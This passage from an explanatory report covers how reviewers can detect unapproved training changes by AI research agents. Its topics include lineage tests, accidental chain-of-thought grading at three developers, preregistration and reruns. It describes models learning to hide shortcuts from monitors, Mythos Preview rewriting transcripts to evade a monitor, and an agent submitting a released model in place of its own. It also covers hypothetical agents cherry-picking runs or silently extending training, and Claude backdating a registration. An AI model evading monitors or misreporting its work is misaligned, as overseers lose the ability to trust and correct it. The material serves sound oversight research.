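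The formal guarantee is much weaker than the large gap suggests. The method classifies two checkpoints as related if their score exceeds the highest score among independently trained models. With seven such models for comparison, the false-alarm rate is guaranteed only to be at most one in eight.

Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, provide a test with exact probabilities. It relies on the hidden units in a layer having no natural order. If two models started from independent random weights, there is no reason for the fifth unit in one to resemble the fifth in the other. The test pairs each unit in one model with the most similar unit in the other, as far as possible, and checks whether the pairs line up in the original order. If they do, the test calculates how often unrelated models would line up that well by chance.

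Zhu and colleagues applied the method to all 210 pairs from 21 models with the LLaMA-2 architecture. It identified all 69 related pairs, including some with a model that had received 750 billion tokens of further training, over a third of the amount originally used to train LLaMA-2.

Someone can hide a model's origin from this test by shuffling the hidden units, which leaves the model's behaviour unchanged. Zhu and colleagues therefore offer a second test that realigns the units first. It doesn't give exact probabilities, but it separated related from unrelated pairs in their experiments and also works on models with different architectures. It also identified which layers of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model Meta had used to build a smaller one. Shuffling doesn't affect Thakur and Khoury's score either. However, in a test on small networks, an attacker could push that score down to the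 threshold while losing 1.5% in performance, so a determined attacker might still hide a model's origin.

The filter study suits these tests well because its 40 final models have the same architecture. A reviewer could compare all 780 pairs. If every run had its own seed, nearly all the pairs should look unrelated, and runs 17 and 23 should stand out. Any other related pair would suggest an undeclared restart or merge. The check fails if the agent gave filtered and unfiltered runs matching seeds, because models with the same initial weights would be related from the start. The agent might reasonably have done this to reduce noise.

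Neither test shows which model came first. Shang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Attesting Model Lineage by Consisted Knowledge Evolution with Fine-Tuning Trajectory*, try to at least estimate how many generations separate two models. They train a separate network to judge whether the difference between two models looks like the result of fine-tuning. For families of small image classifiers, similarity scores typically peaked at 0.83 to 0.88 for a parent and child, 0.54 to 0.57 for a grandparent, and 0.39 to 0.45 for a great-grandparent. Unrelated models mostly scored below 0.2. A reviewer could use such scores to reject a grandparent presented as the parent. The method needs more material than the others, including known family trees to learn from and the parent's initial weights.

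A lineage test can also miss a substitution like Kimi K2.5's in PostTrainBench, where the agent submitted a released model instead of one it had trained. If the released model descended from the same starting weights the agent was supposed to train, the submission would pass the test. Comparing the submitted file's hash with the released model's would be a better check, as long as the agent hadn't altered the file.

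These weight tests cannot detect distillation. Thakur and Khoury's distilled students scored about 0.002 against their teachers, no higher than unrelated models, and Zhu and colleagues define a distilled model as independent. If the filter study's agent had improved its filtered models by training them on the answers of a much stronger model, comparing the weights would not reveal it. A reviewer would have to find the stronger model's answers in the training data, or find the calls that produced them in a log the agent couldn't edit.

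## How do unapproved training changes come to light?

Unapproved training changes come to light when someone compares the training that people authorised with the training that ran. The best-documented cases are accidents that three AI developers disclosed in 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each found that automated grading had covered their models' written reasoning, which they had meant to leave ungraded. Mistakes in the companies' training pipelines, not AI agents, caused these changes, but a reviewer would have to look in the same places if an agent had caused them.

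### Approved, submitted and executed

A reviewer needs three accounts of a run: the specification that people approved, the configuration that someone submitted, and the computation that took place. A program can compare the first two field by field. The third has to come from the job itself, because a configuration is only a request. Suppose the reviewer of the filter study lines them up for run 23, which resumed from run 17:

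| Item | Approved | Submitted | Ran |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training steps | 20,000 | 20,000 | 20,000, on top of 2,000 from run 17 |
| Filter threshold | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Source text | June copy | Latest copy | September copy |

The threshold change is easy to spot because the first two columns differ. The extra training is harder to spot because the configuration specifies the approved 20,000 steps. But the starting checkpoint had already been trained for 2,000 steps, so the final model trained for 10% longer than anyone authorised. The "latest" source text may well have been the June copy on the day of the approval. Rerunning a sample of the training steps can show whether the declared training took place, but not whether anyone approved it.

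The size of a code change is a poor guide to its effect. Suppose a grading program should receive only a model's final answer. If a programmer changes one word and passes it the variable `transcript` instead of `answer`, the program also receives everything the model wrote before its answer. Reformatting 2,000 lines of the same program can leave its behavior unchanged. In the filter study, the agent could delete the single line that removes test questions from the training text, which might raise the score by more than the filter does.

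A file can also start to behave differently without being edited. A library update may change a default that the file relies on, or a colleague may put new text in the folder it reads. A program that removes a model's reasoning before grading may look for the markers around that reasoning. If the next model uses different markers, the program removes nothing and the reasoning reaches the grader, but comparing the code with last month's version shows no change. The reviewer therefore has to compare the library versions, data hashes and settings that the job actually loaded, and for a grader, some of the text it received.

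### Grading that reached the reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning, known as a chain of thought (CoT), before they answer. In reinforcement learning (RL), a model attempts a task, a grader scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Each attempt is called an episode or trajectory. The grader can be a program or another language model.

Developers want to read a model's reasoning because it sometimes reveals that the model is about to cheat. OpenAI's *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from March 2025, reported that agents found shortcuts that were more complex and harder to detect as the company scaled up RL, and proposed monitoring their reasoning to catch them. But if a grader marks an attempt down because the reasoning mentions a shortcut, the model can improve its score either by avoiding the shortcut or by no longer mentioning it. *Predicting when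 RL training breaks chain of thought* notes that earlier studies disagreed about whether RL makes reasoning less revealing in this way in practice.

In late 2025, Anthropic stated in the system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (a developer's report on a model's abilities and safety tests) that it had continued to refrain from training on the model's chain of thought (Anthropic, 2025). In April 2026, Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) disclosed that a technical error had given reward code access to the model's chain of thought in about 8% of RL episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In some cases the code included preference models, which score how good a response is. The error affected only computer use through a screen, office work, and a small set of science and engineering problems. It had also affected the training of Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic's description of the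 error doesn't explain how staff found it, and the company redacted some of the surrounding text.

It wasn't the first such incident. A critique by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, lists two more. Graders had seen Claude Opus 4's reasoning, apparently because Anthropic hadn't settled whether it wanted to prevent this. A separate error had exposed the reasoning to graders in fewer than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. Anthropic noticed that leak but missed the other one in the same model.

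According to a news item from the investment platform Webull, Anthropic estimated in its August 2026 risk report that reasoning had also leaked into reward calculations for two later models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, in at least 2.7% of episodes. Anthropic said new controls should bring the share below 0.1%.

OpenAI found its own errors by building a system that automatically detects when training has graded a model's reasoning, and running it over past training runs. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* reports that the scan found language models used as graders had been shown the reasoning of several recent models, some of them already released. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. OpenAI can now use the same system to catch the error in new runs.

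Shortly before this, Redwood's critique of Anthropic had praised OpenAI for apparently keeping its models' reasoning out of training. That conclusion was reasonable given the public evidence, but it was wrong. OpenAI's record had looked clean from outside because nobody had run a scan to check it.

Google's case is smaller but has the clearest measurements. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) explains that a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's reasoning as well. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from an existing small run that was not part of any production model. Over the course of training, the model's use of words associated with cheating fell by 61%, but signs of cheating in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it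 left unmentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If those signs track the number of shortcuts, then for every 100 shortcuts at the start, 11 of them unmentioned, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them unmentioned. Someone counting suspicious words would have concluded that cheating had fallen by more than half. Google then stopped showing the grader the model's reasoning, and in a comparable run the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at roughly the same rate. This is good evidence that the penalty made the model mention its shortcuts less often, although it comes from one small run and doesn't show how much any released Gemini model hides.

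### How much damage the grading did

Anthropic doesn't know how much the error changed Mythos Preview, but considers it plausible that the model became somewhat better at keeping secrets or at reasoning without showing it. One test, SHADE-Arena, gives a model a hidden side task and measures how often it completes the task undetected. In transcripts with long reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. This rise doesn't show that the error had an effect, because Mythos Preview is far more capable than its predecessors, and the most recent of those had the same error.

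Anthropic judged that this and other process errors posed no significant safety risk at the model's level of ability, but conceded that more capable models would require more rigour. Redwood Research mostly objects to the process and thinks the direct harm is limited for now. It acknowledges that Anthropic's safety argument relied little on readable reasoning, so the company may have taken more care over what it did rely on. That is a fair defence of the risk assessment but a weaker one of the pipeline, since a team that wrongly believes it has kept a rule for three consecutive models probably has problems beyond that rule.

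OpenAI argued that its own error probably did little harm, because its graders gave much the same scores whether or not they could see the reasoning, and because a measure of monitorability stayed fairly constant over the affected stages of training. *Monitoring Monitorability*, the source of this measure, defines monitorability as how well an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether it will cause harm. OpenAI also repeated the training of GPT-5.4 Instant, but not GPT-5.4 Thinking, and found no effect on the score.

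Redwood Research mostly agreed. Its reviewer, who had seen a draft and discussed it with OpenAI staff, wrote that the investigation removed about 80% of the extra worry the error had caused. The remaining doubt is about rare events. If the model mentioned power-seeking goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and the grader marked it down only in those cases, the model could learn to stop mentioning those goals without visibly changing the average grades or the monitorability score. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed something of this kind at roughly 3%.

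Under those assumptions, the grader would have punished the reasoning in 0.0015% of trajectories (1.5% × 0.1%), or about one in 67,000. The review gives ten times that figure, apparently by mistake. If the whole run contained ten trillion tokens, as the reviewer guesses, that share would still be 150 million tokens. The correction weakens the argument but doesn't refute it, because OpenAI keeps the scale of its RL training confidential.

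OpenAI's best reply is a set of experiments in which it deliberately graded reasoning and looked for changes. All but one involved more affected samples than any of the released models, and the properties it measured barely changed. The reviewer found this compelling for those properties, such as how confident the reasoning sounds, but pointed out that a model might stop mentioning bad intentions much sooner than it changes its tone. Further experiments on rare admissions of bad intentions could test this directly. The reviewer judged that a reader who assumed OpenAI had selected its evidence to look good would not be convinced, because parts of the case depend on information the company hasn't shared.

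The OpenAI and Google results can be reconciled by comparing how each company's training treated the reasoning. Google's penalty targeted shortcuts, which the reasoning mentioned, while OpenAI's graders could see the reasoning but apparently paid little attention to it. A small share of episodes under Google's penalty might therefore do more damage than a large share under OpenAI's graders. The percentages measure how badly a rule failed, but they are a poor measure of how the failure affected the model.

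Accidental grading may not be the main reason that models' reasoning becomes less informative. Training on a model's final answers can also change how it writes its reasoning, and a new model can pick up habits from the outputs of older ones. For example, Anthropic selected some training data from earlier models' transcripts using filters that could read the reasoning. Redwood Research therefore warns against focusing too much on this error.

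### Rules that a program can check on every run

A rule such as "graders must not see the reasoning" is only useful to a reviewer if someone can test it. Redwood proposes two cheap tests. In the first, a person reads 100 random samples of the exact text that reached the graders. The formula for spot-checking training segments also gives the chance that at least one of these samples shows the error:

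| Case | Share affected | Chance that 100 samples show it | Samples for a 95% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview | 8% | 99.98% | 36 |
| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | At least 2.7% | At least 94% | At most 110 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | 78% | 199 |
| Anthropic's new target | 0.1% | 10% | 2,995 |
| Earlier Opus 4.6 error | Under 0.01% | Under 1% | About 30,000 or more |

Nobody will read 30,000 grader inputs, so reviewers have to sample them, and random sampling is inefficient here. The 8% error was confined to a few kinds of task, so one or two samples from every training environment (a type of task together with its grader) would probably have found it sooner. The tiny Opus 4.6 error was concentrated near the end of training, which is a reason to sample by date as well. Reviewers also need to know what to look for, because a transcript full of reasoning looks normal to someone who hasn't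 been told that graders shouldn't see it.

The second test can run on every environment because it doesn't need anyone to read the trajectories. A program takes an old trajectory, alters only the reasoning, and checks whether the reward changes by more than it does when the grader scores the same text twice. However, this only detects whether the reasoning affects the reward, while the rule forbids the grader from seeing the reasoning at all. A grader that sees the reasoning but reacts only to rare confessions would probably pass, because few of the altered trajectories would contain one. A simpler automatic check would be to plant a distinctive string in the reasoning and search for it in the grader's input.

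Redwood estimates that a few person-hours would have been enough to notice the leak in Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to build. These are an outsider's guesses. Redwood also openly speculates that many groups at Anthropic were building environments in parallel and nobody was responsible for making sure that every environment followed the rule. The obvious remedy is to give each training rule a named owner and a check that runs before every job.

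Anthropic already checked its environments before training for other faults, namely exploitable rewards and instructions that didn't match what the grader rewarded. It found and fixed many problems but missed some. It also monitored episodes during training. When it tested a key part of that monitor on known shortcuts, the monitor caught about 90% of them often enough to raise a serious alarm. The monitor missed one shortcut because the prompt described it as permissible, a technique developers use to stop bad habits from spreading beyond training. A check has to compare a run with what people approved, because an instruction inside the run doesn't count as approval.

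The same tests show why an agent shouldn't be able to practise against the check. When Anthropic had Mythos Preview rewrite flagged transcripts once, none of the shortcuts fell below the alarm threshold. Given up to 50 attempts and a view of the monitor's reasoning, the model got about 40% of them below it. Anthropic considers this unrealistic for its own training, since it doesn't train models against the monitor. But a research agent has much the same opportunity if it can read each rejection and resubmit a configuration until the check passes.

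Some changes also need a second person's approval. In the filter study, the agent could change how often a job prints its progress, but any change to the test questions, the training data, the starting checkpoint or the grader would need approval from someone other than the person who commissioned the work. Keeping the list of protected settings short matters more than having a strict procedure, because a reviewer who has to approve every change will soon approve them without checking. The approval should be tied to a hash of the exact specification, so that any later edit invalidates it.

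Alerts should be based on the same list. If they depended on the number of changed lines, a reviewer would be alerted to the reformatted program but not to `transcript`. A difference in a protected setting should stop the job and alert both the approver and the agent. For run 23, counting steps from the original random weights and requiring equal totals on both sides of the comparison would have been enough to catch the extra training.

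### Looking back when a new check exists

OpenAI's scan found old errors because the company still had the records. Other discoveries have also come from reviewing old records. *Anthropic Risk Report*, Zvi Mowshowitz's commentary on Anthropic's August report, describes a test in which models had unintended access to the open internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites three times. Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted a large review of past activity.

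A safeguard can also be missing for a long time. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on contractors' conversations from May 2025 to April 2026. This wasn't a training change, but the gap is the same because people had specified the filters and assumed they were running. A daily test message that the filters should block would probably have exposed the problem within a day.

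It therefore makes sense to run each new check on old jobs as well as new ones. This is possible only if the company has kept the data the check needs, which for accidental grading is the text that the graders received. Configurations alone might not reveal that the stripping program had stopped working. A rescan also finds only the fault that the check was written to find. If it shows that a past run broke a current rule, someone then has to trace which later models trained on the outputs of the model from that run.

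Old checkpoints are worth retesting for a similar reason. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro is better at controlling what it writes in its reasoning than any current model. Nobody knew this when Google released the model, because the benchmark that measures this ability didn't exist yet.

### Comparing checkpoints before and after a change

If the training records are incomplete, a reviewer can compare an earlier checkpoint of the model with a later one, which researchers call model diffing. The simplest method is to give both checkpoints the same prompts and compare how often each behaviour appears. This works well for common behaviours but badly for rare ones. Suppose the earlier checkpoint admits to a bad intention in one answer in 1,000 and the later one never does. On a test of 1,000 prompts, there is a 37% chance that the earlier checkpoint makes no such admission either, in which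 case the two would look identical on this behaviour.

Scores vary between seeds, so a reviewer of the filter study should first compare two unfiltered runs to see how much variation is normal. A difference larger than that may still have an approved cause. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that RL and training on model-generated data can increase a model's control over its written reasoning. Better base models and some architecture changes also let a model solve more problems without writing out its reasoning. OpenAI expects its models to become harder to monitor in this way as they improve, so a fall in monitorability after training is a reason to check the records but not by itself a sign that someone broke a rule.

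Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties* compared Gemini's behaviour across training stages and found that most of its safety-relevant traits seem to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning (SFT), in which a model learns to imitate example responses. RL contributed less than the team had expected. The team cautions that this may not apply to other models or to later versions of Gemini. Even so, a reviewer who compares checkpoints only from before and after RL could miss the stage that produced a trait.

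In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) investigated some odd behaviour, including blackmail in a highly contrived test and confusion about dates. They compared Gemini with Olmo, an openly available model, and varied parts of the fine-tuning. They found that both behaviours came largely from the teacher, the model that had written the example responses. For some small sets of prompts, getting the responses from a different teacher removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts and their responses did not.

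This is a problem for anyone who approves training data by reading it, because a change of teacher can alter the model while the prompts stay the same. A specification therefore needs to name the teacher. Filtering out the bad examples may not help, since the behaviour can survive in examples that look harmless. Engels and Nanda's method can point a reviewer to the teacher, but they don't yet know which examples, or which features of them, carry the behaviour.

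The other approach is to compare what happens inside the models. A language model represents information as patterns of internal activity, and researchers can train a small extra network to break these patterns down into features, each ideally active for one recognisable kind of content, such as French text or an apology. If the extra network is trained to find one shared set of features for both checkpoints, a reviewer can list those that only one checkpoint uses, or uses much more, and read the passages that activate them. The reviewer does not have to guess in advance which behaviour changed. In the filter study, a feature that appeared only in run 23 and was active on the wording of the test questions would strongly suggest data leakage.

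But the feature list depends on the extra network, which can miss a change or make a shared feature look new. A person or another model also has to interpret each feature. Even a large internal difference may have no effect on behaviour. The method is better for suggesting what to test than for proving that somebody changed the training.

Neither kind of comparison alone identifies the cause, since a checkpoint that hides more of its reasoning could have learned to do so from an accidental grader, an older model's transcripts or ordinary RL. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (December 2026) addresses part of this problem with a method called Trait Selection Decomposition, which measures the training pressures that make a trait more or less common during RL. Apollo and its co-authors, including researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood, tested it on several RL pipelines.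 A reviewer could use such measurements to check whether a particular grader was rewarding the model for hiding its reasoning, provided that someone had thought to measure this and had kept the episodes.

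## What does registering experiments in advance add?

Registration lets a reviewer see how many attempts were made to get a result, and what the agent had set out to show before it knew the answer. Even a complete log of the best run contains neither. Most of the evidence on whether registration works comes from medicine, because machine learning researchers have hardly tried it.

### A log, a registry and a preregistration

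A log covers only the experiments that ran. A registry also includes experiments that never launched, and a preregistration states in advance what would count as success. Suppose the log shows that run 23 of the filter study scored 63.0%. The registry might show that the agent had also tried 39 other versions of the filter. A preregistration would show whether the agent had chosen run 23's version beforehand or only noticed it after seeing the scores.

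Even with a complete registry, an agent can choose which result to emphasize after seeing them all. Unless it recorded in advance which comparison mattered, it can report accuracy if accuracy rose and training speed if it didn't. Preregistration also needs a registry, since otherwise an agent could file 40 plans and mention only the one that succeeded.

### What an entry contains

The entry below borrows from several published forms. In *Pre-registration for Predictive Modeling*, Hofman, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2023) ask whether the researcher has already looked at the test data. In *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, Vaccaro (2026) asks how many versions the researcher tried during development. The registrations for Dong's *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit* (2026) fix a budget, a stopping rule and "kill conditions", the results that would refute a hypothesis.

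| Field | Entry for the filter study |
|---|---|
| Type | Confirmatory (a test of a stated hypothesis) |
| Hypothesis | Filtering at a threshold of 0.5 raises test accuracy |
| Main measure | Accuracy of the final checkpoint on a named version of the test set |
| Comparison | 20 filtered and 20 unfiltered runs of 20,000 steps, with seeds that the scheduler draws after registration |
| Success rule | An average gain of at least 0.5 points |
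| Exclusions | None. A crashed run resumes from its own last checkpoint |
| Earlier looks | Five thresholds tried on validation data, none on the test set |
| Budget and stopping | 320 GPU-hours, no early stop |
| Approval | Approver's name, the time, and a hash of the full specification |

If the filter did nothing, luck would produce an average gain of 0.5 points about one time in 40. When the study ends, the system should add the result, whatever it is, to the entry.

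Plans can change after registration. Suppose the agent discovers after 12 runs that the evaluation script marks some correct answers as wrong. It should leave the original entry alone and file a numbered amendment saying that it will fix the script and rescore every run, and that it has already seen 12 scores. A reviewer can then judge whether the change favours the filter. Researchers can also register some changes in advance. Vaccaro's template allows rules such as switching to harder questions if accuracy in a pilot exceeds 90%.

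Dong's paper shows how an AI agent can register experiments in practice. Under Dong's direction, Claude designed, ran, analysed and wrote up studies of how well AI models find faults in other models' work. For every study that called a model, Claude registered the study before the first call. In one study, it committed to reporting a plateau from repeated readings of the same code only if the eighth reading added less than one percentage point to the share of faults found. The eighth reading added 1.93 points, so the paper reports diminishing returns but no plateau. Five registered hypotheses failed the criteria set for them in advance.

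The record also has lapses. Claude committed one amendment together with the material it governed, and another after two pilot readings that the amendment was supposed to govern. In the worst case, Claude registered an analysis a day after computing the result, in a document where it wrote that the registration came first. Dong discloses all of this and withdrew the document. Claude may have lost track of the order of events, but the timestamp on a registration has to come from a system the agent doesn't control.

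### The best of 40 runs

Suppose that the study's 40 runs are 40 variants of the filter, none of which helps, and that many earlier runs have fixed the unfiltered accuracy at exactly 61.0%. Each variant's score then differs from 61.0% only by luck, with a standard deviation of 0.8 points. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the highest of 40 is on average 2.16 standard deviations above the mean:

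expected best score = 61.0 + 2.16 × 0.8 ≈ 62.7

So an agent that tries 40 useless filters and reports the best should expect to announce a gain of about 1.7 points. A gain of 2.0 points is 2.5 standard deviations, which a single useless filter reaches 0.62% of the time. The chance that at least one of 40 does so is

P = 1 − (1 − 0.0062)^40 ≈ 22%

| Useless filters tried | Expected gain of the best | Chance that at least one gains 2.0 points | Gain that the best would reach only 5% of the time |
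|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.6% | 1.3 points |
| 5 | 0.9 points | 3% | 1.9 points |
| 40 | 1.7 points | 22% | 2.4 points |
| 200 | 2.2 points | 71% | 2.8 points |
| 1,000 | 2.6 points | 99.8% | 3.1 points |

How strongly a score of 63.0% supports the filter therefore depends on how many runs it came from, which the agent's report may not mention. If it is the score of the one variant the agent planned to test, it is good evidence that the filter works. If it is the best of 40 variants, it is only 0.3 points above the expected best score from 40 useless filters. If it is the average of 20 filtered runs, compared with 20 unfiltered ones, the gain is about eight times its standard error (the typical size of a chance difference between two such averages), which is too large to plausibly be luck.

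Assuming an exact baseline is generous. If the 61.0% came from a single unfiltered run, even one planned run of a useless filter would appear to gain 2.0 points about 4% of the time. Coming first out of 40 doesn't count against a filter, since a filter that works would probably come first too, so the score alone can't distinguish a filter that works from a useless one. Agents in controlled tests have selected results by their test scores, so a reviewer shouldn't assume that the only run reported was the only run performed.

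### What happened in medicine

Researchers running a clinical trial can measure dozens of outcomes and report whichever improved. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for cardiovascular disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published later. Researchers had registered all of the later trials in a public database before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

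The drop is striking, but the two groups of trials also differ in everything else that changed in cardiology around 2000. Ordinary care improved, so new treatments had less room to improve on it. The institute was directly involved in nearly 80% of the later trials, while outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones. Fewer promising drugs may have been reaching trials, though Kaplan and Irvin doubt this because nearly all the treatments had been studied before. They say their data can't establish what caused the drop.

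Twelve of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some cardiovascular outcome other than the registered one. If researchers had been free to choose the outcome, they could have reported almost half of the trials as successes. This evidence is more persuasive because it doesn't depend on comparing one decade with another.

Registration achieves little unless someone compares the entry with the report. *COMPare* (Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues, 2019) did this for all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in 2015, and found discrepancies in 58. The reports contained 365 new outcomes that the authors hadn't declared as new. The count of 58 overstates the problem, because one missing secondary outcome was enough to include a trial, and the authors had correctly reported 76% of the primary outcomes. But the team accepted any change that the authors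 openly declared, so all the discrepancies were undeclared changes.

The team sent the journals a correction letter for each of the 58 trials. The journals published 23, and two rejected every letter they received, although all five had endorsed the reporting standard.

Later audits found similar results. *Discrepancies between pre-specified and reported primary outcomes* found a major discrepancy in a primary outcome in 76 of 285 gastroenterology and liver trials (27%), most often a change in when the outcome was measured. An agent would do the equivalent if it scored the checkpoint from step 18,000 when the entry specified step 20,000. *Dissemination and outcome reporting bias in clinical malaria intervention trials* found that the primary outcomes in 124 of 466 publications didn't match the registered ones at all, and that only four publications gave specific reasons for a mismatch.

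So registers haven't stopped researchers from switching outcomes, but they have made it possible to count the switches. Checking one trial took Goldacre and colleagues between one and seven hours, mostly because they had to find the outcomes in prose. If a research agent fills in structured fields and the evaluation service reports the scores, a program could do most of the comparison in seconds. Someone would still have to act on any discrepancies, which the journals failed to do.

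### Attempts in machine learning

van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer (2021), in *Preregistering NLP research*, drafted questions for researchers who study language processing. A workshop at NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, went further and reviewed papers before their experiments had any results. PMLR's *NeurIPS 2020 Workshop on Pre-registration in Machine Learning* contains 23 of them. The conference repeated the exercise in 2021. NeurIPS's *The pre-registration workshop* explains that reviewers had to assess the argument and the design because there were no numbers to compare. But preregistration didn't spread. *Reproducibility* (2025) notes that AI venues still don't require it and argues that they should, while accepting that it can lengthen projects and add to researchers' stress.

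Interest in registering experiments in advance has revived because language models make it easy to try another version of an experiment. Vaccaro tested whether models show anchoring, in which an estimate shifts towards a number that the person or model has just seen. Across 2,430 reasonable combinations of model, prompt and analysis, the results ranged from a strong shift towards the number to a strong shift away from it, so a researcher could have published either result or a finding of no effect.

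Ordinary preregistration offers weak protection for experiments on language models. In a study of people, the data don't exist when the researcher registers the plan, but a language model is always available, so a researcher can run the analysis and see the result before registering the plan. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM* (Thomas, Gligorić and Shah, 2026) therefore proposes registering the analysis and then running it on the first suitable model released afterwards. The wait would have averaged about two weeks over the period studied.

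Researchers tried 11 configurations of prompts and settings on 20 models, using two questions where the true effect was zero. One question asked which of two days' food had fewer calories, and the second day had fewer about half the time. When a configuration produced a false effect on one model, it did not produce one on the next model in 32 of 44 cases for the food question and 17 of 23 for the other question. In the part of the study that the researchers had preregistered, the false effect disappeared in six of seven cases.

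These results are weaker evidence about the next model than they seem. The food question used 100 items and counted any score of 53% or more as a false effect, a threshold that coin tosses would reach about 31% of the time. Of the 184 valid results that the paper lists for this question, 44 (24%) reached that threshold. A configuration that reached it on one model reached it again on the next 27% of the time, so it was hardly more likely to do so than any other configuration. Most of these false effects were probably luck, as with the best of 40 filters, and any fresh test would have exposed them.

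In the filter study, seeds drawn after registration provide a fresh test without any wait. New seeds wouldn't help if the agent had tuned the filter to the test questions, because the filter's advantage would remain when the seed changed. In that case, the confirmatory runs would need new questions.

### Exploring first and registering later

Many machine learning researchers would object that their work can't be planned this way. *Reproducibility in Machine Learning for Health* (2019) called copying the practice directly from epidemiology "likely an impractical solution" because developing a model is exploratory by nature. Nobody can know the best threshold for a filter without trying a few. A plan that fixed a poor learning rate on the first day could waste all 320 GPU-hours. A researcher who had to register every guess would also soon register them carelessly.

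The usual reply is that only the confirmatory runs need a fixed plan. In the first part of Hofman and colleagues' form, the researcher defines the problem before training, then experiments freely on training and validation data. In the second part, the researcher records the final model and any changes to the original plan before opening the test data. Vaccaro likewise asks only that researchers label exploratory results as exploratory.

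In the filter study, the agent could spend 20 runs on exploration, each recorded automatically by the registry. The agent would then register its best variant and make ten filtered and ten unfiltered runs with new seeds. The total would still be 320 GPU-hours, but the company would give up half of the exploration. A true gain of 2.0 points would be more than five times the standard error of the comparison, so the smaller confirmatory test would easily detect it.

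This answers most of the objection, but it works badly for a model so large that the company can train it only once. The agent can still register a prediction for that single run, and a prediction that comes true is much better evidence than an explanation written afterwards.

People can also fill in a form without understanding it. Hofman and colleagues watched six PhD students use their form, then asked what they would do if the test score came out lower than expected. Three said they would keep to the plan. The other three described steps that involved going back to the test data, which the form is meant to prevent. With a research agent, a company can enforce the rule through the evaluation service, which could refuse to run the test set on any checkpoint not named in a confirmatory entry.

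### When an agent registers thousands of experiments

A careful registration takes a person hours, which limits the number of registrations. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) proposes that AI scientists register each hypothesis in a public repository before any simulation or laboratory test. Software could do this automatically, so skipping it would have to be deliberate, and later systems could learn from the recorded failures. These are advantages, but automation would also remove the limit that human time places on the number of registrations.

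An agent could register each of the 40 filter variants as a separate confirmatory experiment before running it, with a gain of 2.0 points as the success rule. There would still be a 22% chance that at least one useless filter passed, and the agent could truthfully report that result as preregistered. It could also register opposite predictions and cite whichever came true.

A reviewer therefore has to count related entries. This is difficult because the agent writes the descriptions and could present 40 variants of one idea as 40 different ideas. Counting by test set is safer because every confirmatory run needs a score, and the evaluation service can report how many times it has scored runs on the same questions. SciCheck's public ledger provides a similar count of attempted training plans. Runs outside these systems would appear only as unregistered compute.

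Even when every experiment is registered and counted, most of the successes can be false. Suppose an agent registers 1,000 ideas, of which 20 work, and each test has a 5% chance of passing a useless idea and an 80% chance of passing a good one. About 49 useless ideas and 16 good ones would pass, so three-quarters of the preregistered successes would be false even though the agent had followed every rule. A higher bar removes most of the false successes but also rejects more good ideas. With 1,000 single-run tests of filters, the bar would have to be 3.1 points, and a filter with a true gain of 2.0 points would miss it more than nine times in ten.

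Rationing the confirmatory tests would be better. The agent could register as many exploratory runs as it liked, without anyone reading the entries one by one. Each confirmatory test would need a person's approval and several new seeds, and would use up one of a limited number of uses of the sealed test set. The agent would then have to choose which of its 1,000 ideas to put through a confirmatory test, as a researcher with a small budget does now.

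## When does a rerun confirm a result?

A rerun confirms a reported score if the new score falls within a range that the reviewer chose beforehand and a false claim would probably have produced a score outside that range. Honest results can fail because of luck or rounding if the range is too narrow, while almost any result passes if it is too wide. To choose the range well, a reviewer needs to know why two runs of the same code differ and by how much.

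### Why identical code gives different numbers

The most obvious cause of variation between reruns is the random seed. *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025) varied the initial weights and the data order separately for a language model with 300 million parameters, training five models each way. The final loss (the model's error in predicting text) had a standard deviation of 0.0076 when only the initial weights varied, 0.0072 when only the data order varied, and 0.0082 when both did. Fixing only the initial weights or only the data order therefore removes little of the variation.

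The data order can also change between runs with the same seed. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that ordinary data-loading software arranges the batches differently when the number of GPUs changes. A reviewer who repeats an eight-GPU run on two GPUs may therefore be training on different batches. PyTorch's *Bringing Elastically Deterministic Data Loading to TorchTitan with Zephon* (2026) describes a tool that keeps every batch the same when the number of GPUs changes.

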